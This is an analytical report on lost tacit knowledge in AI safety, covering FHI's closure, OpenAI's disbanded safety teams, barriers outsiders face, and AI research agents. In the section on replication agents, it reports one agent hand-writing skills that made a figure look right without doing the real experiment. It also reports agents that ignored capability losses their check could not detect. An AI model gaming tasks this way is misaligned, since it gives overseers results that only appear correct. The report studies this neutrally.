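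Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, blames FHI's closure on "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he admits that FHI invested too little in its relations with the university. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, heard that FHI had a reputation for being difficult to deal with. The university gave him only a general statement, so what we know about its motives comes mostly from the people it let go.

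Much of the research at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had already moved elsewhere before it closed. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the University of Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's rules and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Jan Leike, who had worked on technical safety at FHI, later helped create RLHF. In its closing statement, FHI said it expected its former staff to keep working on the same questions, at Oxford and elsewhere.

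FHI's clearest losses came before it closed. Jan Kulveit had led an FHI project that forecast the first wave of COVID-19, and he wanted to expand it to give the whole world medium-range forecasts and warn of a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the expansion never happened because the university found it too difficult to accept the funding, partly because Kulveit would have spent some of it on outside software engineers. FHI also lost its lead researchers and most of its junior ones because of the freeze, and they left one at a time. Bostrom told Ough he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. He may be right that a quick end would have done less damage, since a group with funding could leave together, as the governance team did.

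It is harder to say whether FHI's way of working was lost. Sandberg quotes a member who thought nobody could copy it from a template, because it depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture. The member thought an administrator who reproduced the organisational structure would be running a cargo cult. Collins would call that intellectual culture collective tacit knowledge. But the same member thought it had already spread to other groups, and people who had shared it for years still remembered it after FHI closed in April 2024.

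### OpenAI's reorganisations

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was meant to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it with Leike. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams and had started doing so weeks earlier (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024).

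Some of the work continued. Kokotajlo said several people had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. According to Gizmodo (2024), John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, was to lead research on the risks of more powerful models, but in August he left for Anthropic, where Leike had also gone. In December 2023 the team had published a paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Anyone can still read it, but by the end of August 2024 at least five of the twelve people who wrote it had left the company.

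As at FHI, part of the loss came before the team dissolved. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that it never got anything close to that and that managers routinely rejected its requests for more. One of them said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Those ideas may be the most valuable thing lost, but outsiders can't judge because nobody has published a list of them. The sources also said that Sutskever was the only member with enough influence inside the company to argue successfully for computing power. A successor could not have inherited that influence along with his files.

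The AGI Readiness team, which advised OpenAI on how prepared the world was for advanced AI, ended in October 2024 when its head, Miles Brundage, left, planning to start or join a nonprofit. Quartz reported that the team's economists would move to the new chief economist, and Fortune (2024) quoted Brundage as saying that the others were "distributed among other teams". Soon afterwards, a researcher who had worked closely with Brundage on tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and the possibility that AI systems are sentient resigned, telling colleagues that they could no longer see a place to do this kind of work inside OpenAI.

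That is the most direct evidence of loss at OpenAI, because it comes from someone who could have stayed and who identified the work that no longer had a place there, but it is only one person's account. The company continued to test its models for dangerous capabilities, so the damage was probably greatest in unusual subjects such as AI sentience, which few other people there had a reason to take up.

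OpenAI set up a smaller team, Mission Alignment, in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. In early 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had transferred all seven of the team's employees. Joshua Achiam, who had led them, became "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the change and, according to Data Phoenix, said that the members were doing similar work in other roles. It did not say which roles, so nobody outside can check how similar the work is. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) notes that Achiam had also left by August.

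*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI was merging its safety and research groups. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson says in an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks.

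The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a team still exists when its members work in different places and share a manager. The Next Web worried that no single team could now see all the risks together, because a model might combine abilities that look tolerable separately. But the specialists may learn more by sitting beside the engineers. In early August OpenAI slowed down its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a threshold the company calls critical, so somebody there could still make that judgement, though OpenAI hasn't said who did.

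Google planned to move its AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind in early September 2026 and into the organisation that handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team would keep its internal relationships but be further from the people who build the models. Some employees feared that the move would make the team less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models.

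Repeated departures can also leave a company with few people who remember why it does things a certain way. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". This is partly because OpenAI has grown so fast, but most of his colleagues can't have been there when the company wrote its first safety procedures.

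### Evidence from weapons design and biology

Researchers in other fields have studied such losses more closely. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that the world could partly uninvent nuclear weapons if it stopped designing them. They interviewed designers, mostly at American laboratories, who said that computer simulations of a weapon were only approximations and that learning when to trust them took years of practice. If those designers retired without training anyone, their successors would have the documents but need to rediscover some of the judgement.

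MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at the countries that built the bomb after the United States. British scientists who had worked on the wartime project came home with detailed knowledge of the design, yet Britain took from 1947 to 1952 to build and test its own version, longer than the original project had taken. The delay fits their argument but doesn't prove it, because Britain also had less money and had to produce its own plutonium. Their argument is also about a practice that stops everywhere for so long that no practitioners are left, whereas people at several other organisations were still doing similar research when OpenAI disbanded Superalignment. The comparison works better for a skill that only one team had, such as running a particular internal tool, or making the nuclear weapons material Fogbank, a skill that was lost.

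In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), MIT economist Pierre Azoulay, with Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, compared the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who had died early and unexpectedly with the collaborators of similar scientists who were still alive. Unexpected deaths are useful here because they have little to do with how well the research was going, whereas people often leave a team because it is in trouble. After a death, the collaborators' output, weighted by journal quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and stayed lower. For a scientist with 40 active collaborators, that adds up to the work of two or three people, in addition to the scientist's own.

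The decline was greatest among collaborators who worked on similar topics. Being in the same building made less difference, so the survivors probably missed a source of ideas more than daily company. If so, members of a dissolved team should lose less, because they can still call each other. But they could also lose more, since a closure breaks up many partnerships at once, and members who join a competitor are partly out of reach. Leike's former colleagues can read what he publishes at Anthropic, but neither side can freely discuss unpublished work. A drop of 5 to 8 per cent is a reasonable but rough first guess for the people left behind.

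### Can a closure help?

Azoulay and Graff Zivin's later study with Christian Fons-Rosen, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), found an effect in the opposite direction. It examined the fields of 452 leading life scientists who died while still active. Their collaborators published less in those fields afterwards, but people who had never worked with them published about 8 per cent more. The newcomers made up the shortfall within about five years. Their papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader was alive.

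This supports the view that a prominent group can keep other approaches out, even without meaning to. But it is a poor guide to what happened after Superalignment dissolved. The leaders whose presence might have discouraged newcomers stayed in the field, Leike in a senior post at Anthropic and Sutskever at a company he founded. Newcomers also needed access to powerful models, which the closure of a team inside OpenAI didn't give them.

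A better argument for dispersal is that people take their skills with them. FHI relied on this. It gave researchers contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30 per cent of them, so most people it trained soon worked elsewhere. Its staff had wound down its work on human enhancement because they had decided that AI and global catastrophes would matter more. Sandberg took some comfort that FHI "did not live past its time", since institutes can lose their purpose and keep using money that others need.

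That would be a good defence if these groups had been closed because their research was unproductive, but the Oxford faculty seems to have acted mainly over administration. OpenAI has a somewhat better case. After Leike's resignation, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that safety work should rely more on testing the models under development than on theories about future ones. A company that believes this could reasonably move its researchers. But OpenAI disbanded the team days after both its leaders had quit, and according to most of Kahn's sources, it had never given their approach the computing power it had promised, so nobody can now tell whether the approach would have worked.

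### Attempts at a handover

FHI made the most thorough attempt to leave a record. Sandberg's final report runs to more than 90 pages and covers the institute's history, findings, successes and failures. He calls it an oral history that is neither unbiased nor complete. Oxford's research archive received the report on 12 April, four days before the closure (Future of Humanity Institute, 2024). A small website links to the report, FHI's technical reports, old versions of its site, seven books and dozens of papers.

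Apart from the final report, nearly all of this was already public. The report's chapter on failure covers organisational mistakes, such as misjudging how messages would sound to the rest of the university and keeping an informal structure after the institute had outgrown it. These lessons are useful to anyone founding a similar institute, but less useful to a researcher who wants to know which arguments looked promising for six months and then failed. FHI lost the ability to update its official website in 2022, two years before it closed, so an organisation that expects trouble should copy its records to somewhere it controls.

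Moving a whole project probably preserves more knowledge than describing it does. The governance team left Oxford together and kept its working relationships. FHI also passed its research on risk in the insurance industry, which no longer suited FHI, to another Oxford institute, which continued the work with new collaborators. Both moves happened while FHI was still running and had staff who could answer questions.

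Appointing a successor is quicker but depends on that person staying. Schulman left OpenAI within three months of taking over Superalignment's research area. Dylan Scandinaro joined the company from Anthropic in February 2026 to run Preparedness but had moved to a narrower job by August.

People who leave can also write down what they think went wrong, as Coordinal's founder did, but this can be risky. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter to Bostrom that he shared with staff and a few allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. Somebody else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that it was well meant but "set us back administratively by about a year". OpenAI's old non-disparagement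 agreements made such candour even riskier.

A departing expert's document is also likely to have gaps, because of what Collins called mismatched salience. A successor who tries to run the tool or repeat the experiment while the expert watches will find the gaps within days. For this to happen, their employment must overlap by a few weeks, but Superalignment's two leaders resigned in the same week.

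## How much does unwritten knowledge disadvantage outsiders?

Outsiders here are researchers without regular access to the people, documents or models of the main alignment groups. They may have nobody to ask about what isn't written down, whereas people who leave a safety team can still call their former colleagues. Outsiders may therefore repeat work that has already failed, choose problems that insiders have quietly dropped, go months without anyone catching a mistake, or misjudge what fellowships and employers want.

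Outsiders probably repeat failed experiments, because most failures go unpublished and insiders hear about some of them in conversation. This is an inference, since nobody has counted how often it happens. Insiders also hear mainly about failures in their own circle, so a team at one company can repeat a rival's mistake as easily as a student can.

The claim that outsiders choose problems insiders have abandoned is also an inference. DeepMind's interpretability team announced in March 2025 that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. If its members had begun to doubt the method three months earlier, a student in their office could have changed plans in December, while a student elsewhere might have started a sparse autoencoder project in January. But insiders can be wrong about what to drop. In the life sciences, newcomers who had never worked with a field's leader wrote unusually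 influential papers after the leader died, so not knowing what leaders think may sometimes help.

One independent researcher's testimony suggests that outsiders' mistakes can go uncaught. In the comments on *So you want to contribute to AI governance research*, this researcher described giving up a project after the preparatory work because someone else's paper had covered it. Without much mentoring or feedback, the researcher found it "genuinely hard" to tell whether the question and the methods were right. Insiders can have similar problems. Kwa's team at MIRI had a mentor and still heard the main objection to its work late.

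Only for the selection criteria are there measurements, and nearly all of them come from one programme.

### Who gets into MATS?

The MATS fellowship received 2,210 completed applications for its tenth cohort, in summer 2026. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the sixth cohort had 1,184 and the seventh 878. MATS made about 120 offers in 2026, to roughly 5 per cent of applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from April 2026, puts the rate at many other fellowships below 3 per cent, although many of them accept fewer people than they have room for. It projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish such programmes in 2026. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the field employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time people.

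With 18 applicants for each place, MATS would turn away many able people even if it published all its criteria and applied them perfectly, so these numbers don't show that outsiders lack knowledge. Which applicants succeed is more informative.

MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* covers 2,203 applicants, who could each name two referees. Mentors ranked the applicants they wanted. They ranked 19.6 per cent of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2 per cent of the others. Part of this gap is an artefact, because the others include many people whom MATS rejected at the first stage, before they had named a referee. Leaving out the 412 applicants with no referee on record raises the lower figure to 8.9 per cent (137 out of 1,541), so applicants with a referee inside the field were still more than twice as likely to be ranked.

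In the previous cohort, mentors gave an average rating of 7.31 to the 54 fellows without a referee from a safety organisation and 7.65 to the 32 with one, according to MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* This is mild evidence against favouritism, because if mentors had held strangers to a higher standard, the strangers who got in should have done better than the other fellows. But two of the four things mentors rated were knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, and people who already know the field have had more chance to acquire that knowledge and to learn how to express that commitment.

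Some of the criteria are easier to meet for people who know the community. The 2026 application asked people to rank the risks from AI. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, applicants got a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their ranking matched a reference ordering. A regular reader of LessWrong could probably guess much of that ordering, but someone who had thought hard about AI risk on their own might produce a different one and lose points.

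About 26 per cent of that year's applicants had applied before. MATS (2026), an overview of the selection data, found that they did better than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them got through the early stages. They may have learned what kind of answers the form called for. They may also have gained experience in the meantime, or the people who reapplied may have been those who had come close before.

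### "A random person from the internet"

Getting a job depends even more on knowing people. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many organisations had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they wanted staff who could work alone from the start. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from someone whose judgement they knew. Ordinary academic references were little use because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

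Relying on references is a reasonable way to avoid bad hires, but it means newcomers need a job in the field to get the reference that leads to one. Alex Altair, who found it easier to recruit people he knew, told Transformer that an applicant he didn't know was "literally a random person from the internet". Some jobs are never advertised. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 advertised openings at eight safety organisations in June and classed about four of them (6 per cent) as within reach of someone early in a career.

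Experienced people from other professions also struggle to find out what employers want. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews from 2026, 18 of them with professionals trying to enter the field. Nine candidates didn't know which signals mattered. One had been told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. Another described "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand". Most of these people came forward after reading an article about how hard the transition is, so frustrated candidates are probably overrepresented. But five people on the hiring side independently described questions that were meant to be about values but actually tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended.

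Some of this knowledge is merely unwritten. An employer that wants people who have attended certain events could say so in the advertisement. Other criteria may be tacit, or just vague. One recruiter had to screen candidates for "taste" and "judgment" without a shared definition of either. Even people whose job is to bring talent into the field have trouble finding out what it needs. Weronika Zurek joined a fellowship to work on this and expected to find plenty of posts about it. She reports in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) that the important insights were typically unwritten, or in unpublished documents that people passed on at conferences.

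Meeting people is much easier in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where the field is concentrated. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find a Bay Area safety researcher who has no close friends in the same office or at a leading AI company. MATS runs its programme mainly in Berkeley and London, and MATS's *Winter 2026* urges fellows to attend in person because much of the value comes from day-to-day contact.

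### Has private research made outside research pointless?

About four years after MIRI stopped publishing most of its work, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that much independent safety research had become ineffective, for two main reasons. AI companies no longer explained how their newest models worked, so outsiders were studying old ones, and their findings might not hold for the new ones. Some safety research also existed only inside the companies, so outsiders would waste time reinventing it.

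The writer mentioned a reply to the first point, that there is still plenty to discover in small models and the details of a model's design may not matter much. The writer countered with an experiment in which Anthropic made a model noticeably easier to interpret through a fairly minor change to its design. If small changes matter that much, a finding about last year's model could be out of date.

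Old models are less of a problem now, because outsiders can get much better ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, as rapidly catching up with closed ones. A researcher with enough computing power can look inside such a model, retrain it and break it on purpose.

But an employee may have access to more than the weights. *Let's have more partial insiders* also lists earlier checkpoints, training data, reward models and reinforcement learning environments. Someone with only the finished weights can show that a model cheats on programming tasks, but may be unable to find out which part of its training taught it to cheat. The post uses "partial insider" for people who have some of this access without being employees. According to Transformer, some employees report having little more access than academics.

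*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* derives a prediction from each side of the disagreement. If safety research needs the newest models, discoveries should cluster around their release and come mostly from the companies that make them. If it doesn't, academics and nonprofits should make many discoveries with open models, including models that are years out of date. Much of the research on sparse autoencoders and circuits fits the second prediction, because it used Gemma 2 or even GPT-2. So does a count of papers accepted in 2026 at two large machine learning conferences, ICLR and ICML. A language model classified 999 of them as AI safety, and of the 954 whose full text was available, only 150 had a detectable link to any of the safety organisations, programmes and funders on a list. The count misses some links and gives trivial and important papers the same weight, so it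 shows that people outside the established groups produce many papers but doesn't measure how important those papers are.

The writer's point about unpublished research has held up better. People who download a model still can't see what its developer tried and abandoned. Anthropic's informal notes and DeepMind's released autoencoders help, but they cover only what the companies choose to release. Some work is almost entirely closed to outsiders. Teichman's report for MATS says nobody outside the leading companies can study how to build safeguards into a product, because a change that prevents one kind of harm must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power is often difficult for independent researchers. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to a fund for independent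 alignment research, including conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading companies.

The argument therefore seems right about product safeguards but wrong about much of interpretability and theory. To avoid the disadvantage, an outsider can choose a topic whose evidence is in a downloadable model or on paper.

### Weeks or years?

People disagree about how long an outsider needs to catch up. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on earlier conversations with a handful of people at AI safety organisations about hiring for operations, management and similar jobs. Several thought that a competent senior professional could gain a working knowledge of AI safety in weeks for most of these jobs, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. They described one senior hire who started with no experience of AI safety, learned enough in weeks and made the organisation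 much more effective.

A commenter who had run a small AI safety organisation was sceptical. The commenter said newcomers would need either a lot of individual mentoring, which the commenter doubted anyone provided, or learning materials that don't exist. People who said catching up took weeks probably had low standards, in the commenter's view. The commenter also said that anyone can reduce the field's competing worldviews to a few bullet points and feel that they understand them, and admitted to having made this mistake.

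The two sides may have had different jobs in mind. The commenter agreed that an accountant might do well without much context, but worried about people who would later be promoted into jobs that involve strategy. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), several of the 38 organisation leaders surveyed said that an introductory course or a fellowship could give talented people enough context for any job except technical research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* is closer to the commenter's view on people who recruit, train and place others. Its writer, who had relied on a six-month fellowship with a mentor, says they need a lot of tacit knowledge that they can't bring from another field or learn in a reading group.

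A small test could settle more of this than further interviews. An organisation could collect 20 decisions it has faced, such as which of two projects to fund, and ask new staff after four weeks and again after six months what they would have done. If their answers at four weeks were as good as those of experienced colleagues, newcomers would need only weeks to catch up. Someone would have to judge the answers by how the decisions turned out, because otherwise the test would only measure how quickly people learn to agree with their colleagues.

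### What insiders don't know

Alignment researchers are themselves outsiders to other fields and can miss what those fields already know. For example, Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. It also cites a paper warning that people who study scheming in AI may repeat the mistakes of the scientists who tried to teach apes language 50 years ago. A close-knit group that expects to find something can read too much into ambiguous behaviour. In both cases the knowledge is in print, so alignment researchers can learn it by reading or by working with someone who has read it.

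Knowledge of government is harder to get from books. Teichman found that many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. A handbook can teach those facts, but he thought that a sense of political timing, or of how to work with people across party lines, was tacit and required direct experience.

A long-standing member of the alignment community had the same difficulty when trying to bring together the two groups at a co-working space. The alignment people could hold sessions on their favourite concepts, but the writer couldn't think what the professionals might teach in return, because so much of their skill lay in doing things. Someone from an international organisation suggested asking professionals how a real AI policy proposal would fare inside an institution they knew. They could point out which department would block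 it and why, details they might never think to mention in a lecture.

Insiders can also misread the people who have this knowledge. In a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience wrote that several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. She replied that her profession constantly has to act quickly on incomplete information, which sounds like good preparation.

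### Money, computers and visas

Outsiders may struggle for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. Some can't afford months of unpaid work or a flight to an in-person trial, and others can't get a visa. At the end of their program, members of the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort named their publication record and funding as the biggest remaining obstacles to a career in AI safety. But they had just spent months among mentors and colleagues, so their answers may only show which obstacles remain after people have learned the unwritten knowledge.

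The success of fellowships doesn't favour one of these explanations over another. MATS reports that 75 per cent of people who took part before 2026 now work in the field. But it gives fellows a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing resources, housing, a mentor, colleagues and someone who can later give them a reference, and it chose them because they looked promising.

A trial could separate the effect of lacking unwritten knowledge from the effect of lacking money and computing. MATS rejects hundreds of applicants who reach its later stages, and 240 of them could take part from wherever they live. A random half would get a grant and computing credit. A separate random draw would give half of them two hours a month with an experienced researcher, who would tell them what had already failed and read their early results. Sixty people would therefore get both kinds of help and sixty would get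 neither. A year later, judges who didn't know who was in which group would score everyone's research and count the dead ends that an insider could have prevented. For each kind of help, the trial would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect if the help raised scores by 0.36 standard deviations. The advisers would have to stay anonymous and write no references, because otherwise the trial couldn't distinguish the benefit of their knowledge from the benefit of having them as contacts.

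The effect of referees would be much easier to test. A fellowship could hide the referees' names and employers from mentors for a random half of its applicants. If applicants with a referee from a safety organisation kept their advantage, mentors must be seeing their experience elsewhere in the application. If the advantage shrank, some of it came from the referee's name or employer.

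## Do AI research agents lack the knowledge that was never written down?

Like an outsider to alignment research, an AI agent (a model that can run programs and work through a long task by itself) learns mostly from text. Its training therefore leaves out whatever researchers only said to each other or kept in private documents. Agents now do a growing share of the research at AI companies, so it matters whether this missing knowledge holds them back.

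*Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), a paper on social science, argues that AI systems "have no access to the tacit dimension" of research, such as a sense of timing or of which questions still interest people in a field. The opposing view is that agents can find out for themselves what nobody told them. The British physicists who couldn't build a laser from written sources might have succeeded if they could have tried 150 versions in two days.

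### Filling the gaps in a paper

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers without seeing the original code. They graded the attempts against 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, developed with one of the original researchers for each paper. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 per cent. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6 per cent, while people with machine learning PhDs scored 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts.

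Agents have improved a lot since then, though the newest scores come from Code-Dev, an easier version of the test that grades the code without running it. In 2025 o1 scored 43.4 per cent on Code-Dev. In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's model developer, reported 93.0 per cent for its Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Agents have little difficulty left when they can use the original code, and the maintainers of *CORE-Bench Hard*, in which agents rerun published code, have declared it solved.

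Some agents score around 90 per cent on Code-Dev, which is surprisingly high given how much the papers leave out. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, compared PaperBench's requirements with the papers and found that the text fully specified only 45.4 per cent of them, and 37.3 per cent of those about writing code. PaperBench supplies some of the missing information by including the original researchers' clarifications with each paper. Newer models may also have trained on the code for these papers, which date from 2024. Agents may be guessing the rest competently, since many settings have a usual value.

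In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure where the missing details come from. They defined each of Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge by what an agent needs to recover it. For relational knowledge, it needs the code of the papers that the target paper cites. For somatic knowledge, it must also run its own code and observe the results, and for collective knowledge it must compare many papers in the field. Their agent reproduced 40 papers with results that differed from those of the official code by 10 per cent on average. When the agent could not run and correct its code, the gap rose from 11 to 50 per cent for recommendation systems and from 10 to 52 per cent for time series.

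So trial and error recovers a lot, but probably less than these figures suggest. Code that crashes counts as a 100 per cent gap, so part of the rise reflects programs that never ran. Li and colleagues also define tacit knowledge as what the agent can recover with all these resources, so their study couldn't have found any that the agent couldn't recover. Most of these details, such as the dimensions of a matrix, seem to be unwritten knowledge that an engineer could have stated in a line, unlike how to balance a bicycle.

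### Practice worked better than instructions

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, August 2026) treats the missing details as something an agent can learn to handle. The team made 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers, blacking out one results figure for each task. An agent had an hour and one-seventh of a GPU to produce the figure from its own experiments. This was usually too little to repeat the original study, so the agent had to decide what a faithful smaller version would look like.

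Falck and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Faraday, to direct a much larger coding agent, OpenAI's Codex. A second Codex agent read the code from each attempt, sometimes reran it, and scored the attempt on five criteria, including whether the experiment tested what the paper described. Before training, Faraday did worse than any other agent in the comparison, even with Codex's help. After training, it beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex working alone on 73 per cent of the machine learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60 per cent of tasks from scientific fields it had not trained on.

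One task came from a paper about an agent that learns skills by exploring a game and then uses them on new problems. Claude wrote the skills by hand, including some that solved the test problems, so its figure looked right but didn't show whether the agent could learn skills by exploring. Faraday ran the exploration and let the agent develop the skills.

Falck and colleagues also tested whether better instructions could match training. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote Codex's instructions 24 times, using the earlier attempts and the judge's comments. The final version correctly described Codex's recurring mistakes, but Codex did not do meaningfully better with it. This resembles the difference between reading research advice and practising with correction. However, the test covered only one way of writing instructions, and Faraday had trained on the same judge's scores, so it may partly have learned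 what that judge scored highly.

The judge's preferences are only loosely related to human ones. On tasks chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed about them, its rankings had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.19 with those of human experts, which means the judge and a human ranked a given pair of attempts in the same order about 60 per cent of the time. Two humans agreed about 65 per cent of the time. In a separate study of 41 cases in which the judge strongly favoured Faraday, human experts preferred it to both rivals in 29, compared with about 14 expected by chance.

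Every agent did worse on newer papers. Falck and colleagues suspect this is partly because the models' training data contains less about those papers, and partly because newer experiments need more computing power. If the first reason is right, agents succeed partly because other people have spent years discussing the older papers and writing code for them. There is little such discussion or code for an alignment result published last month, and none for a private draft.

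### A briefing and a scoreboard

Agents do particularly well when each attempt is quick and gets a score. In a 2026 study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to train bad behaviour out of small open models. The ten problems they chose included deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

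The five agents had in writing much of what a new researcher would pick up from colleagues. Each received a briefing that defined the bad behaviour, named the benchmarks and set out the rules. Four other agents had surveyed the literature and written up each method as a short recipe, including its settings. The five agents also shared a forum with the code and score of every attempt.

Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks by the fraction of the possible improvement it achieved, (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline). A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 had closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which discouraged them from neglecting any one benchmark. For example, the ordinary average of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.63, but the geometric mean is 0.43. The best methods closed from 26 per cent of the gap for sycophancy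 to 96 per cent for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). The top method for each of the ten problems also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems. On average, the agents outperformed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. In another 30 runs, agents that started from a human's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. The comparison is uneven, because the researchers couldn't test or revise their proposals, whereas the agents' best method was the best of about 150. But making that many attempts is a real advantage of agents, because it gives them less need for the research taste required to pick a good method straight away.

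Written context still seemed to help. In trials on sycophancy, removing the forum cut the result from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent of the gap, and removing the literature survey cut it from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, though each figure comes from a single run.

Human judgement also shaped the scoring. Chen and colleagues picked the problems, read about 25 examples and 25 model answers before accepting a benchmark, and decided which abilities the models must not lose. Their check for lost abilities could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. On a test of following instructions, the winning models' scores fell for all ten problems, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Anyone who had released a commercial model would probably have objected to these losses, but the agents had no incentive to avoid losses that the check missed.

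### Developers who knew their own code

In 2025 there was evidence that AI tools slowed some experts down because the tools lacked context. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The trial randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

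Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons. DX, a company that studies developer productivity, describes one of them as undocumented knowledge of the code, which the programmers had and the AI lacked. One programmer compared the AI to a new contributor who didn't yet understand the project. The trial did not isolate this cause from the others.

The slowdown has probably disappeared. METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The original group now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new group took an estimated 4 per cent less. METR thinks the true benefit is larger because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some programmers refused to join if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had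 held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand.

If undocumented knowledge were the main obstacle, AI should have helped more in the new group, which included younger and smaller projects with less history to know. The estimates suggest that AI helped less there, but they are too imprecise to rule out this explanation.

Agents inside an AI company may have less of this problem, since the company can let them read its private code and documents. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of an Anthropic researcher. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and the calculation assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before.

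### Finding the insight but misjudging the idea

METR also tested an early, since superseded version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine learning task. According to a summary page headed *METR*, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights, which it hadn't read anywhere, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. METR estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to think of, build and test what the model found. But the model lacked the taste that good researchers have. It judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

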